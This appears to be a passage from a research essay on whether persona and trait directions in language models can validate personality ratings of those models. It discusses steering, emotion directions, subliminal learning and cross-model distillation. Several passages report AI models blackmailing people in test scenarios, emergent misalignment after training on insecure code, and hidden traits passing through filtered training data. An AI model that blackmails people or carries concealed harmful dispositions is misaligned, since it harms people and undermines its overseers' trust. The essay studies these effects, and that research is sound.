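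Zhang and colleagues also selected features that had already changed the model's answers, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested the directions their methods produced without first discarding any that didn't work. The two teams set different standards for success. Zhang's team checked whether the scores fell in the right order, with the unsteered model in the middle. A random direction that pushed every score steadily one way or the other would produce the right order for one trait half the time, and for all five about once in 32 tries. Kocielnik's control is much stricter for any single result. By Zhang's standard, some of the tiny behavioural effects that Kocielnik's team dismissed might have counted as successes.

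Researchers could settle much of this by swapping the tests. They could use Zhang's method to find risk-taking features, then try them on the card and balloon tasks alongside random features and features for quantity. They could also try Kocielnik's trait directions on the advice questions. If the features changed gambling, which the trait directions had failed to do, the method of finding directions would better explain the different results. If both the features and the trait directions changed advice but neither changed gambling, the choice of test would be the better explanation.

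### Larger models and longer tasks

All of these experiments used fairly small models. Kocielnik's four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, Zhang's one has 8 billion and Zhu's main model has 9 billion. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that steering requires access to activations, which the developers of the most capable models do not provide. A larger model's self-description might be more closely connected to its choices, or the model might be better at separating them. The small models give little reason to expect either. When Kocielnik's team tried to make self-report and behaviour disagree, it was noticeably harder with Ministral than with Qwen, although the two models are almost the same size.

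Training may matter more than size. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which models fine-tuned on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could connect choices and self-descriptions that steering changes separately. Repeating the steering experiment on the same model before and after such training would test this.

Another limitation is the reliance on single answers. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) comes closer to observing behaviour. It steers a 12-billion-parameter model along Big Five directions while the model plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Its measures include how often the model forgives, retaliates or is exploited. These are closer to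 what a keeper sees than a stated number of cards is, because the model has to respond to what another player has just done. Adding a questionnaire, random directions and controls for surface cues would test whether a direction that makes a model describe itself as agreeable also makes it cooperate.

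## Is a trait direction the model's own disposition or its concept of the trait?

A direction for cruelty could reflect a language model's concept of the trait without revealing anything about its disposition, meaning its own lasting tendency to behave that way. A novelist has to understand cruelty to write a convincing cruel character, and so does a language model. The model also has to distinguish cruel speech from kind speech to continue somebody else's story, so its activations must carry information about cruelty whether or not it tends to treat people cruelly.

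A personality rating is a claim about a disposition. When Ma and colleagues use a model's position along a persona vector as its extraversion score, they assume the position depends on how the model tends to behave, not only on what its text is about.

### What people think of 2,000 fictional characters

Geng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about what trait directions mean. They compared their 385 directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with people's impressions of fictional characters, taken from an online quiz in which volunteers rate characters such as Hermione Granger on scales from 1 to 100, such as cowardly to brave. More than 3 million people had contributed 77 million ratings. The team dropped scales that weren't about personality, such as hair colour, and kept 2,000 characters. Each character's average score on a trait typically came from about 26 people.

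The team computed how strongly characters' scores on one trait correlated with their scores on another, for every pair of traits. They then computed how similar the model's directions were for each pair, and correlated these similarities with the score correlations.

Three traits are enough to show how this works. The figures below are invented.

| Pair of traits | Correlation in human ratings | Similarity of model directions |
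|---|---|---|
| Kind and friendly | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kind and diligent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Friendly and diligent | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two columns correlate at 0.97. Two of the model's figures are lower than the human ones, but all three are in the same order. Swapping the model's labels for "kind" and "diligent" would change its column to 0.0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the correlation to −0.97. A good match on three traits could easily be luck, because there are only six ways to assign the labels, but luck is not a serious explanation for a good match on 385 traits.

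The correlation was 0.77, far higher than in any of 10,000 random shuffles of the trait labels. Near-synonyms explain little of it, since the correlation was still 0.71 without the pairs of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable. The match was best for traits with obvious behavioural signs, such as empath versus psychopath, and poor for fan-culture scales such as Coke versus Pepsi.

Knowing which end of each scale is more pleasant could account for more of the match. Some of the quiz's scales begin with the pleasant end and others with the unpleasant one. If we reverse "diligent" in the example to "lazy", the human column becomes 0.8, −0.3 and −0.1. A system that knew only which ends were pleasant could give 1 to pairs of scales that begin with the same kind of end and −1 to the others. It would produce 1, −1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the human column. The real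 directions contain more than this, because the match was still 0.61 after the team removed the largest axis of variation, which mostly concerns intellectual competence. But the axis for warmth remained. Turning every scale so that its pleasant end comes first and repeating the comparison would show how much the directions contain beyond pleasantness.

### Do the characters' names do the work?

The human ratings also influenced the directions, because the team had the model play the characters whom volunteers had rated highest or lowest on each trait. Characters rated high for cunning, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, may also be rated high for ambition. If so, the model's cunning responses would often be ambitious too, and the choice of characters would have carried part of the pattern in the human ratings into the directions.

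Geng and colleagues checked this by computing directions from the trait words alone. For the 220 traits where every version of the method worked, the match with human ratings was 0.635 with trait words alone and 0.775 when character names were added. The lower figure is the safer estimate of what the model associates with the trait words themselves.

Given only a trait word, the model did not produce the required ten clear examples of the harmful behaviour for 18 of the 54 scales with one harmful end, which the team attributes to its safety training. Given a character's name as well, it produced enough examples for all 54. So for those 18 traits, the model seldom behaved badly when simply told to have the trait, but it wrote the same behaviour for a character often enough for the team to compute a direction. This is a reason to doubt that the existence of a "vengeful" direction shows that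 the model is vengeful.

### Reading Michael Corleone's lines

The team also tested the directions on text that the model had not written, using Wikiquote lines spoken by 256 characters. The team had not used any of these characters to build the directions, and the lines contained almost no trait words. The team averaged the model's activations over each character's lines, measured how closely the average matched each direction, and compared the resulting profile with the volunteers' ratings.

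Across all 385 traits, the median correlation was 0.33, and about 95 per cent of the characters had a positive correlation. Across the 195 traits with the best match between model and human patterns, the median was 0.40, and the correlation for Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* was 0.77.

Some of this agreement might not be specific to the character. Most heroes and many villains are brave and clever, so a typical character's profile would somewhat match nearly everyone's ratings. The team tested for chance by shuffling the traits, but a typical profile would also pass that test. Shuffling the characters would be a better test, because it would show whether Corleone's lines match his own ratings more closely than they match Aladdin's.

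The model could also have recognised famous lines and drawn on what it had learned about the character, but the failures count against this as a full explanation. People rate Little John in *Robin Hood* as a warm companion, so a profile based on his reputation should have been warm. His lines are blunt, and they gave a cold, selfish profile (a correlation of −0.51). Geng and colleagues conclude that the method picks up how a character comes across in speech, which may differ from what the character is like.

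The success is a bigger problem than the failures for the view that these directions measure the model's own disposition. When Qwen processed Corleone's lines, its activations reflected his personality, or at least his manner, rather than Qwen's own. The same directions would presumably respond to a cruel letter that a user pasted into a conversation. The better a direction works on other people's dialogue, the less we can infer about the model from a high reading, unless researchers can rule out the text as the cause.

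### Human meaning and human mistakes

The match with human impressions makes it more reasonable to name a direction after a trait. A direction called "kind" could have represented politeness, long sentences or anything else that distinguishes the texts used to derive it. If it is close to the direction for "forgiving", far from the one for "cruel" and nearly unrelated to the one for "studious", it has the relations that people expect kindness to have. Cronbach and Meehl would count that pattern as evidence for the name, and it is much stronger evidence than a single correlation between a direction and a questionnaire.

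But the relations come from what people believe about personalities. Geng and colleagues say that their human reference captures shared impressions and not "true" dispositions, which fictional characters don't have. These shared beliefs are an example of the implicit personality theory that Uher and Asendorpf discussed in connection with raters of apes. The patterns of trait relations from two random halves of the quiz volunteers correlated at 0.998, which shows that the beliefs are widespread but doesn't show that they are correct.

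A model that learned from human writing has probably absorbed people's beliefs about which traits go together, so its trait directions are a weaker check on human raters. If people wrongly think that polite chatbots are honest, they will give them high honesty ratings. If people's writing also links the two traits, the model's honesty direction will lean towards politeness, and projections onto it will contain the same error as the ratings.

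A shared error can make ratings and projections agree closely. Let H be a chatbot's honesty and P its politeness, both standardised and uncorrelated. If the ratings and the projections both equal 0.6H + 0.8P, each correlates at only 0.60 with honesty, but they correlate perfectly with each other. If their errors were independent, the expected correlation between them would be 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. An unusually close match could therefore mean that both measures are good or that they share an error.

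Using another language model as the rater would not help, because it learned from much the same writing. A better check would use chatbots that are rude but honest, or polite but dishonest. If the projections for the rude but honest chatbots were low, the direction would reflect the stereotype that links honesty with politeness. Researchers could measure the chatbots' honesty from records of whether their statements were true, rather than from anyone's impressions.

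### Emotion directions respond to anyone in the text

Research on emotions gives more direct evidence that a model can use one direction for many characters. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic researchers on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers collected short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over the stories about the others. The resulting directions responded to emotional text even when nobody had asked the model about feelings.

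The researchers found different directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other person in the conversation. They did not find a separate set for the assistant, and the model used the same directions whether the speaker was the assistant, the user or a character in a story. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the directions for the present speaker overlap with those taken from stories told in the third person.

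Williams thinks these directions may be closer to beliefs about how someone feels than to emotions. The overlap does not prove this, because people also seem to use some of the same mental processes for their own emotions and other people's. Something elsewhere in the model could mark an emotion as the assistant's own. But we can't tell from a high fear reading alone whether the assistant's reply is fearful or the model is processing a frightened character's speech.

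The directions affect behaviour. For example, steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) shows how representing an emotion can differ from expressing it. It classified the emotions in replies by two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, to users' emotional messages. The replies seldom repeated a user's anger or disgust, even though different emotions form separate clusters in Qwen's activations. A model can evidently recognise an angry message and answer it calmly. Adding a one-line instruction to be very emotional greatly changed the style of the replies.

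### Whose happiness does a self-rating describe?

One might check whether a reading describes the model itself by asking the model. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested how well this works in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they computed directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity, much as others compute persona vectors, and measured how activations projected onto them during 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was, and removed the question before the conversation continued.

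The models' ratings of themselves were only weakly related to their projections during the previous reply. A difference of one standard deviation in the projection went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the concept. The relation was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, for projections measured after the question, just before the model answered. Over the ten turns, the projections for happiness, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of themselves rose.

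Asking the model about its feelings shifted the projection by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply. Asking about the length of its last reply shifted the projection just as much, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings.

Steering along a direction changed the corresponding rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, which suggests that the models do use these directions when they choose a number. But the ratings were not specific. A rating was most closely related to the direction for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when guessing among four directions would give 8. (A more sensitive test did find a slight preference for the right concept.)

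The same models also rated how the assistant and the user seemed. Self-ratings correlated with ratings of the assistant at 0.31 to 0.44 and with ratings of the user at 0.27 to 0.38. Some similarity between self-ratings and user ratings is natural, because both parties may be cheerful in a cheerful conversation. But "you" and "the assistant" are supposed to be the same subject, so self-ratings should agree far more closely with ratings of the assistant than with ratings of the user. For focus, they agreed more closely with ratings of the user.

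These results fit a model that rates the tone of the whole conversation when asked for a number. They don't show that the projection before the question was a better measure of the model's own state. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the projection may reflect only the emotion expressed in the text. Happiness and focus also come and go, whereas a trait should last, which might make it easier for a model to report. But a self-rating can't settle whether a direction represents the model's own disposition.

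### The case for a disposition

The best argument that some directions do concern dispositions comes from emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Other teams found that this kind of training moved a model's activations along a direction for an "evil" or "toxic" persona. Adding the direction produced the bad behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour.

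Nobody had told these models to play a villain, and their behaviour changed in conversations unrelated to code. We usually call a tendency a disposition when it shows up across so many situations. Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors act as gateways, each controlling access to a wide range of behaviour the model has already learned.

That may be true of "evil" but not of every trait. Kocielnik's directions, computed from descriptions of thrill-seekers, changed the model's questionnaire answers but not its gambling, which is hard to reconcile with a gateway that works in nearly all contexts. The directions might have worked better if the team had computed them from the model's own risky responses.

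Emergent misalignment also suggests that concept and disposition are not entirely separate in a language model. If the model replies by working out what a certain character would say, its concept of that character's cruelty helps determine its replies. The same direction could then be a concept when the model reads about a villain and part of a disposition when it writes its own replies.

A trait direction only provides a scale, so it is more useful to ask where a model usually lies on that scale than what the direction represents. Two models could have the same concept of cruelty, and even the same cruelty direction, while one is much crueller than the other.

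The Anthropic experiments give a hint that a model's usual position along a direction can be informative. According to Williams, the training that turned the raw model into an assistant raised its average readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered them for "playful" and "exuberant". The shifts were similar in neutral and dangerous scenarios. A shift that persists across situations is more like a disposition than a high reading on one sad story, but it could also come from a consistent way of playing the assistant.

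### Tests that could separate the two

To find a model's usual position along a trait direction, researchers should measure it while the model does work unrelated to the trait, such as correcting grammar or summarising a weather report. The subject of the text could not then explain a high cruelty reading. Ma's neutral prompts come closer to this because they do not tell the model how to behave, but the questions still concern the trait.

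The tasks must also avoid trait words. Keeman (2026) objects in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies of emotion in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so the supposed emotion circuits might only have detected a word such as "devastated". Asking a model to summarise a murder trial would be a poor test of its cruelty for the same reason. Researchers could run thousands of neutral tasks and average the readings, as Tkaczynski's team averaged measurements from each macaque's faecal samples.

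Researchers could also test whether a direction responds specifically to the model's own speech. They could take a harsh reply that the model had written and present the same words as the assistant's reply, as a message from the user, and as a character's lines in a story that the assistant is telling. Any difference in the direction's reading would then have to come from who was speaking. If all three readings were equally high, the direction would be responding to harsh speech in general. The emotion results suggest that many directions would fail this test.

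Passing this test would not be enough, because the model might represent the assistant as harsh without being disposed to act harshly, just as people can be wrong about themselves. So the reading also has to predict behaviour, and it should predict choices that researchers did not use to build the direction.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind for preferences. They built a direction from a model's choices between pairs of tasks, then used it to predict how strongly the model would prefer tasks it had not yet chosen between. Predicted and actual preferences correlated at 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When they built the direction without a whole topic, such as mathematics, and predicted preferences within that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

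Such predictions might depend only on what the tasks are about, so the team also tried making them with a separate text-encoding model, which did worse than the direction. With the ordinary assistant, the direction's reading was 4.52 points higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but when Gemma played an evil persona, it was 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones. The text encoder's scores were still higher for the harmless tasks, though by less than before. A direction that only detected harmful content should not have reversed.

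The direction also distinguishes true statements from false ones, so it isn't purely about preferences and may represent something as general as "good by the current standard". Williams also points out that removing it hardly changed Gemma's natural choices, and that steering with it had no effect in the larger Qwen model. So it may reveal a preference without being its main cause.

This test would be harder for a trait direction, because Gilg and colleagues built their direction from choices and then predicted more choices of the same kind, whereas a cruelty direction usually comes from written responses. Researchers could train 40 variants of one model on different material, measure each variant's activation along the cruelty direction during neutral tasks, and then count how often it harms a third party for a reward. Forty variants would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.43.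 The cruelty direction should also predict this harm better than directions for other unpleasant traits do. If a text encoder could predict the harm equally well from the variants' ordinary replies, the activation measure would add nothing to what an observer can already see.

### The model or the persona?

Even a successful prediction doesn't settle whose disposition the direction reflects. The reversal under the evil persona means the direction follows the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates for having mental states include the model as it runs in a single conversation and the persona it adopts, but they don't settle on one. Williams leans towards seeing the persona as a role, because a model seems to select its character through a few explicit representations, much as an actor keeps a part in mind.

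The observer who rated a chatbot as kind saw one persona, under one system prompt. The persona can change even within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a conversation about the model's own experience gradually moved its activations away from the usual assistant persona. If researchers check the rating by measuring activations under a different prompt, or fifty messages later, they may be measuring a different persona from the one the observer rated.

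## Can a trait direction validate ratings of a model as a hormone or pedigree does for an animal?

A trait direction could in principle support ratings of a model better than cortisol or a pedigree supports ratings of an animal, because researchers can compute it for a particular trait and then use it to steer the model. But very few studies have compared internal readings with ratings across a reasonable number of separate models, and even the smaller hormone studies covered more individuals.

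### Comparing the two cases

| Condition | Hormone level | Pedigree | Trait direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the rater | Good: the assay uses no trait words | Good, unless keepers know which animals are related | Often poor: it starts from trait descriptions, and a judge model filters the responses |
| Prediction in advance | Weak: theories often allow either sign | Weak: nearly every trait is heritable | Good for the sign, but there are many layers and tokens to choose from |
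| Variation among individuals | Usually measured, in small samples | Measured, often with few close relatives | Rarely measured: most studies vary the prompt within one model |
| Ability to intervene | Possible, but slow and with effects throughout the body | Very limited: researchers can foster or breed animals | Cheap, exact and reversible |

A technician can measure cortisol without knowing what keepers mean by "sociable". Trait directions are rarely this independent of the ratings, and they are even less independent if the judge model that filtered the responses also rates the subject. Directions computed from a model's own choices, like those in Kocielnik's gambling tasks, avoid this problem because they are computed without trait words.

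Trait directions give researchers a clearer prediction to test than hormones do. Cortisol could plausibly be high or low in sociable animals, but a direction for agreeableness has failed unless higher projections go with more agreeable behaviour. Researchers can still choose where to take the measurement, though. If a model has 30 layers and they can read each one at the last token of the prompt, at the first token of the reply or as an average over the reply, they have 90 options.

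The model's clearest advantage over an animal is in intervention. Researchers cannot undo a lesion, but they can steer a model at a chosen strength, stop, and rerun the same prompt with nothing else changed. Steering helps to validate ratings only if it changes behaviour, and in Kocielnik's experiment the directions derived from trait descriptions mostly changed questionnaire answers.

The most serious weakness is the lack of individuals, since even ten thousand replies from one model come from a single individual. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns against pseudoreplication, the mistake of counting such dependent observations as independent.

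Studies that do compare models usually include only a few. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured how much distress models express when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. By the eighth turn, more than 70 per cent of conversations with Google's Gemma-27B showed high frustration, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The difference is large, but the paper covered only nine models from five families, so an arbitrary internal measurement would have a one in five chance of also being highest in Gemma.

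In the same research, fine-tuning Gemma on just 280 pairs of better and worse replies reduced both the distress it expressed and its internal signs of negative emotion. This is useful evidence that the two are connected, but it compares one model before and after training, like measuring an animal's hormones before and after treatment.

### Do trait directions last?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by having it imitate sample replies and partly by training it on pairs of better and worse replies.

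Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through both stages. They used 17 checkpoints, or saved copies of the parameters, from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A model with only pretraining does not reliably follow instructions, so they gave it a description of a character called Alex, who was malicious in one version and harmless in the other. The model then continued a text about what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They computed persona vectors in the usual way, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge and filter the continuations.

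The team could compute vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Early vectors still steered the finished assistant, although later ones generally worked better. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that evil vectors computed before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its finished assistant.

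The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones. Vectors for two different traits might be just as close if both reflected general unpleasantness, so the steering results are better evidence that the earliest and final vectors concern the same trait. GPT-4.1-mini also scored the steering results, so the judge was not independent of the vectors, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that it agreed well with people and that a second judge model gave similar results.

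This persistence is not a measure of heritability, because heritability is a share of the variance in a population, and testing OLMo-3 at 17 checkpoints is like testing one animal at 17 ages. Every model that learns from human writing may develop a direction for cruelty. If so, having that direction would have zero heritability, like having two arms, because it would not vary between models.

A direction can also persist through training when the trait does not, because the direction is only a scale for measuring the trait. Training OLMo-3 on better and worse replies weakened the effect of steering it towards evil, but the direction found before that training still worked. To show that a trait persists, researchers would have to track a model's usual position along the direction. To estimate anything like heritability, they would have to do this for many models.

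### A love of cats passed on through numbers

Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the prompt, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

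*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric reason why this can happen. Suppose the student starts with parameters θ₀ and the biased teacher has parameters θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction of length one. If training on the teacher's data changes the student's parameters by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d).

With d = (1, 0), ε = 1 and δ = (0.1, 0.3), the result is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the student moves closer to the teacher even though most of the change is in another direction. Any small enough change with a component along d does the same. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same θ₀.

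A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters, so in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the explanation in the activations. They computed one vector from how the trait prompt changed the teacher's activations and another from how fine-tuning changed the student's. During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. When the team removed the teacher's vector while the teacher generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the behaviour.

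This comes close to the validation that ratings need. The team could compute the teacher's vector before the student existed and use it to predict what the student would later say. Across 16 animals, the vectors that steered the original model better also produced stronger preferences in students, with a correlation of 0.752. But the 16 points are preferences for different animals, not different models, so the correlation does not show that a direction can tell one model's disposition from another's.

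Transmission does not show that a direction means anything either. Blank and colleagues found that student models also learned random steering vectors, which do not represent any trait. Turkheimer's objection to heritability applies here too. If nearly everything can be transmitted, showing that a trait can be transmitted does little to validate its name.

How much of a preference passes to the student model also depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3 per cent of the time when training could change all the parameters freely, and 87 per cent of the time when the team used a rank-1 adapter, which restricts the change in each table of parameters to a single pattern.

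Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of such adapters, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. According to Feng and colleagues, the peak appeared because the earlier team had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference best, and with 500,000 sequences, training all the parameters passed it on too. The effect is therefore real, but the transmission rate can be 3 or 87 per cent for the same data, so it does not estimate how heritable a preference for cats is.

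Some of the transmitted preferences also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief's experiments, a student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt. This is a reason to hesitate before calling the preference a trait, as a keeper would hesitate to call a chimpanzee bold if it were bold only when a particular sign hung on its cage.

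### Fostering a language model

The comparison with heredity is closer when the teacher and student models come from different families. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Gemma answer 20,000 ordinary prompts and removed every reply that a judge model flagged for any negative emotion. A Qwen base model trained on the remaining replies still expressed more distress than one trained on replies from Llama. In another experiment, a Llama model trained on Qwen's replies denied about 35 per cent of documented facts on subjects politically sensitive in China, compared with about 1 per cent before training. A filter had flagged only 4 of the 20,000 replies as related to China.

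Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the models come from different families. When Feng's team trained Llama on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats, Llama named cats only a few per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student. Replies in ordinary language can carry other clues, such as tone, that a filter misses.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment on three traits of Gemini models that resembles giving infant animals to foster mothers. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with replies from different teachers. The tendencies to doubt that the year was really 2026 and to blackmail someone in a contrived test depended on the teacher. Both persisted when the replies came from another Gemini model, but not when the replies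 came from the data used to train OLMo. The third trait, negative emotion, depended little on the teacher and seemed to depend partly on the prompts and partly on the base model.

If researchers trained several base models on data from each of several teachers, they could calculate how much of the variation between the resulting students came from the base model and how much from the teacher. Suppose students built on base model A blackmail in 60 per cent of tests after training on one teacher's data and 20 per cent after training on another's, while students built on base model B do so in 50 and 10 per cent. The averages for the two base models are 40 and 30, which gives a variance of 25. The averages for the two teachers are 55 and 15, which gives a variance of 400. The base model accounts for 25/425, or 6 per cent, of the variation.

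This is a true share of variance, and the nearest equivalent to heritability that a model could have. Like heritability, it depends on the population. If both teachers had been equally inclined to blackmail, the base model would have accounted for all the variation. An animal population exists before the study, but here the researchers would create the population by choosing the models and teachers.

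It would also not show what the trait is. The Google DeepMind team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that passing on the role-playing passes on the blackmail. Conmy found some support for this in a student trained from a Gemma teacher, which blackmailed in about 26 per cent of tests. Deleting the 4 per cent of training examples that involved role-play made no difference, but replacing the teacher's replies to those prompts with another model's cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. Blackmail may be heritable in the way that divorce is, through other tendencies that make it more likely.

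### What counts as an individual model?

For this purpose, a distinct set of parameters is the best candidate for an individual. Changing the prompt only changes the occasion on which the individual is observed, and copying the parameters does not create a new individual. Quantisation, which stores the same parameters less precisely to save memory, does not create one either, for practical purposes.

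Counting published models can therefore greatly overstate how many are useful for a study. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One tree contains an IBM base model and its 146 descendants. Of the 18 direct descendants, 13 are quantised copies and only five are fine-tuned versions.

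Fine-tuned versions of the same base model are separate individuals but close relatives. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, and that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than parent and offspring. An animal pedigree treats these two relationships as equally close, so researchers cannot directly apply its relatedness figures to models. The study shows that developers do not modify models at random, but it compared licences, languages and other published descriptions of the models, not their behaviour, so it does not show that related models have similar personalities.

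How models are related may also be unknown. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry, and proposes inferring it from their parameters. Even a complete family tree based on parameters would miss some connections. For example, Conmy's Qwen students resembled Gemma only because they were trained on its replies.

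Relatives count for less because they repeat some of the same information. Suppose a study has n models, with m from each base. If the base accounts for a share a of the variation in ratings and a share b of the variation in internal readings, the effective number of independent models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab).

With 155 models from five bases, m is 31. If a and b are both 0.5, the effective number is 155 / 8.5, or about 18. If the 155 models came from 31 bases, with five from each, the effective number would be about 78. Adding bases therefore increases that number much more than adding variants of the same few.

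### The missing study

A direct test would compare many models' internal readings with ratings from people who did not know the readings. Its size depends on the correlation researchers expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they need about

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The 5 per cent of shared variation found across animal studies corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and detecting it would require about 155 independent models. Detecting a correlation of 0.43, like the one between sociability and hair cortisol in marmosets, would require about 40. If each base model had five variants and accounted for half the variation in each measure, the required numbers of models would double to about 310 and 80.

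Errors in the ratings would increase these numbers further. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.70 and the readings 0.90, an underlying correlation of 0.22 would appear as about 0.18, and the study would need about 250 independent models. Models have an advantage over animals here, because researchers can ask dozens of people to rate each model and average its activations over thousands of passages, so both reliabilities could be close to 1.

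Few research groups could train 155 models from scratch. A cheaper design would take five base models from different developers and fine-tune 32 variants of each on ordinary material, such as legal documents, recipes or customer service records. The material should not be chosen to make a variant kind or cruel, or come from a teacher model steered along the direction being tested. Blank's results suggest that a student trained on that teacher's output would copy the teacher's vector, so the student's behaviour and its reading along the direction would agree because of how the researchers had made it.

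Raters should see each variant's behaviour in a range of conversations and tasks, without knowing its name or how it was trained. Some tasks should require the variant to make choices rather than describe itself, since self-descriptions can change independently of behaviour. Several people should rate each variant so that the researchers can calculate inter-rater reliability, as they would for keepers rating animals.

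Before anyone rates the variants, the researchers should compute the directions in each base model and register the layer, the token positions and the predicted correlations. Lin also recommends deciding on the unit of analysis in advance. Here it would be the variant rather than the individual reply. Every variant should then process the same neutral passages, so any difference in the readings would have to come from the variants' parameters.

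Moskvoretskii's results make it reasonable to use a direction from the base model to read the activations of its fine-tuned variants. Because evil in Apertus was an exception, there is reason to check that the direction still separates kind from unkind text in each variant.

### Matching directions across architectures

Researchers cannot use a trait direction from Qwen to measure the same trait in Llama. The two models' activation vectors may have different numbers of entries, and even if the numbers match, the twelfth entry in one has no particular connection to the twelfth entry in the other.

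Directions computed separately in two models may measure different things, even when they are named for the same trait. Blank and colleagues computed directions for ten traits in Qwen and OLMo, then tested whether steering each model along its own direction helped it predict the other model's text expressing the same trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on its predictions of ordinary text. Lin similarly argues that researchers should not use questionnaires to compare models until they have shown that the scores mean the same thing in each.

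The units also differ, since a projection of 5 may be large in one model and small in another. Researchers could calibrate the scale in each model with a fixed set of kind and unkind passages, much as people once marked thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water. But recalibrating every variant could erase the difference they were looking for. Fine-tuning that produced a lasting disposition might shift a variant's activations equally on all text. The neutral and calibration passages would then move together, and the calibrated reading would stay the same.

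It would be better to calibrate the scale once in each base model and measure how far each variant has moved from it:

reading = (h_variant − h_base) · v / (v · v).

Here h_variant and h_base are the average activations on the neutral passages, and v is the base model's average activation on the kind passages minus its average on the unkind ones. If v is (3, 4) and fine-tuning has changed the activation by (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 5/25, or 0.2, which means the variant has moved a fifth of the distance from the unkind average toward the kind one.

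The researchers could then test whether variants with higher readings than others from the same base also receive higher ratings for kindness. Subtracting each base's average from both measures prevents differences between the five families from creating a correlation. If the variants are otherwise independent, the 160 variants are just enough to detect a pooled correlation as small as 0.22. Within a single family, the smallest detectable correlation would be about 0.48, so the study could show that the relation holds on average without showing that it holds in every family.

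### Checking the other traits

A positive correlation would still not show that the direction measures kindness in particular. Raters may give every pleasant model high scores for kindness, honesty and patience, and the directions for those traits may also be similar. The study therefore needs ratings and directions for several traits, and the kindness direction should predict kindness ratings better than it predicts ratings of the other traits.

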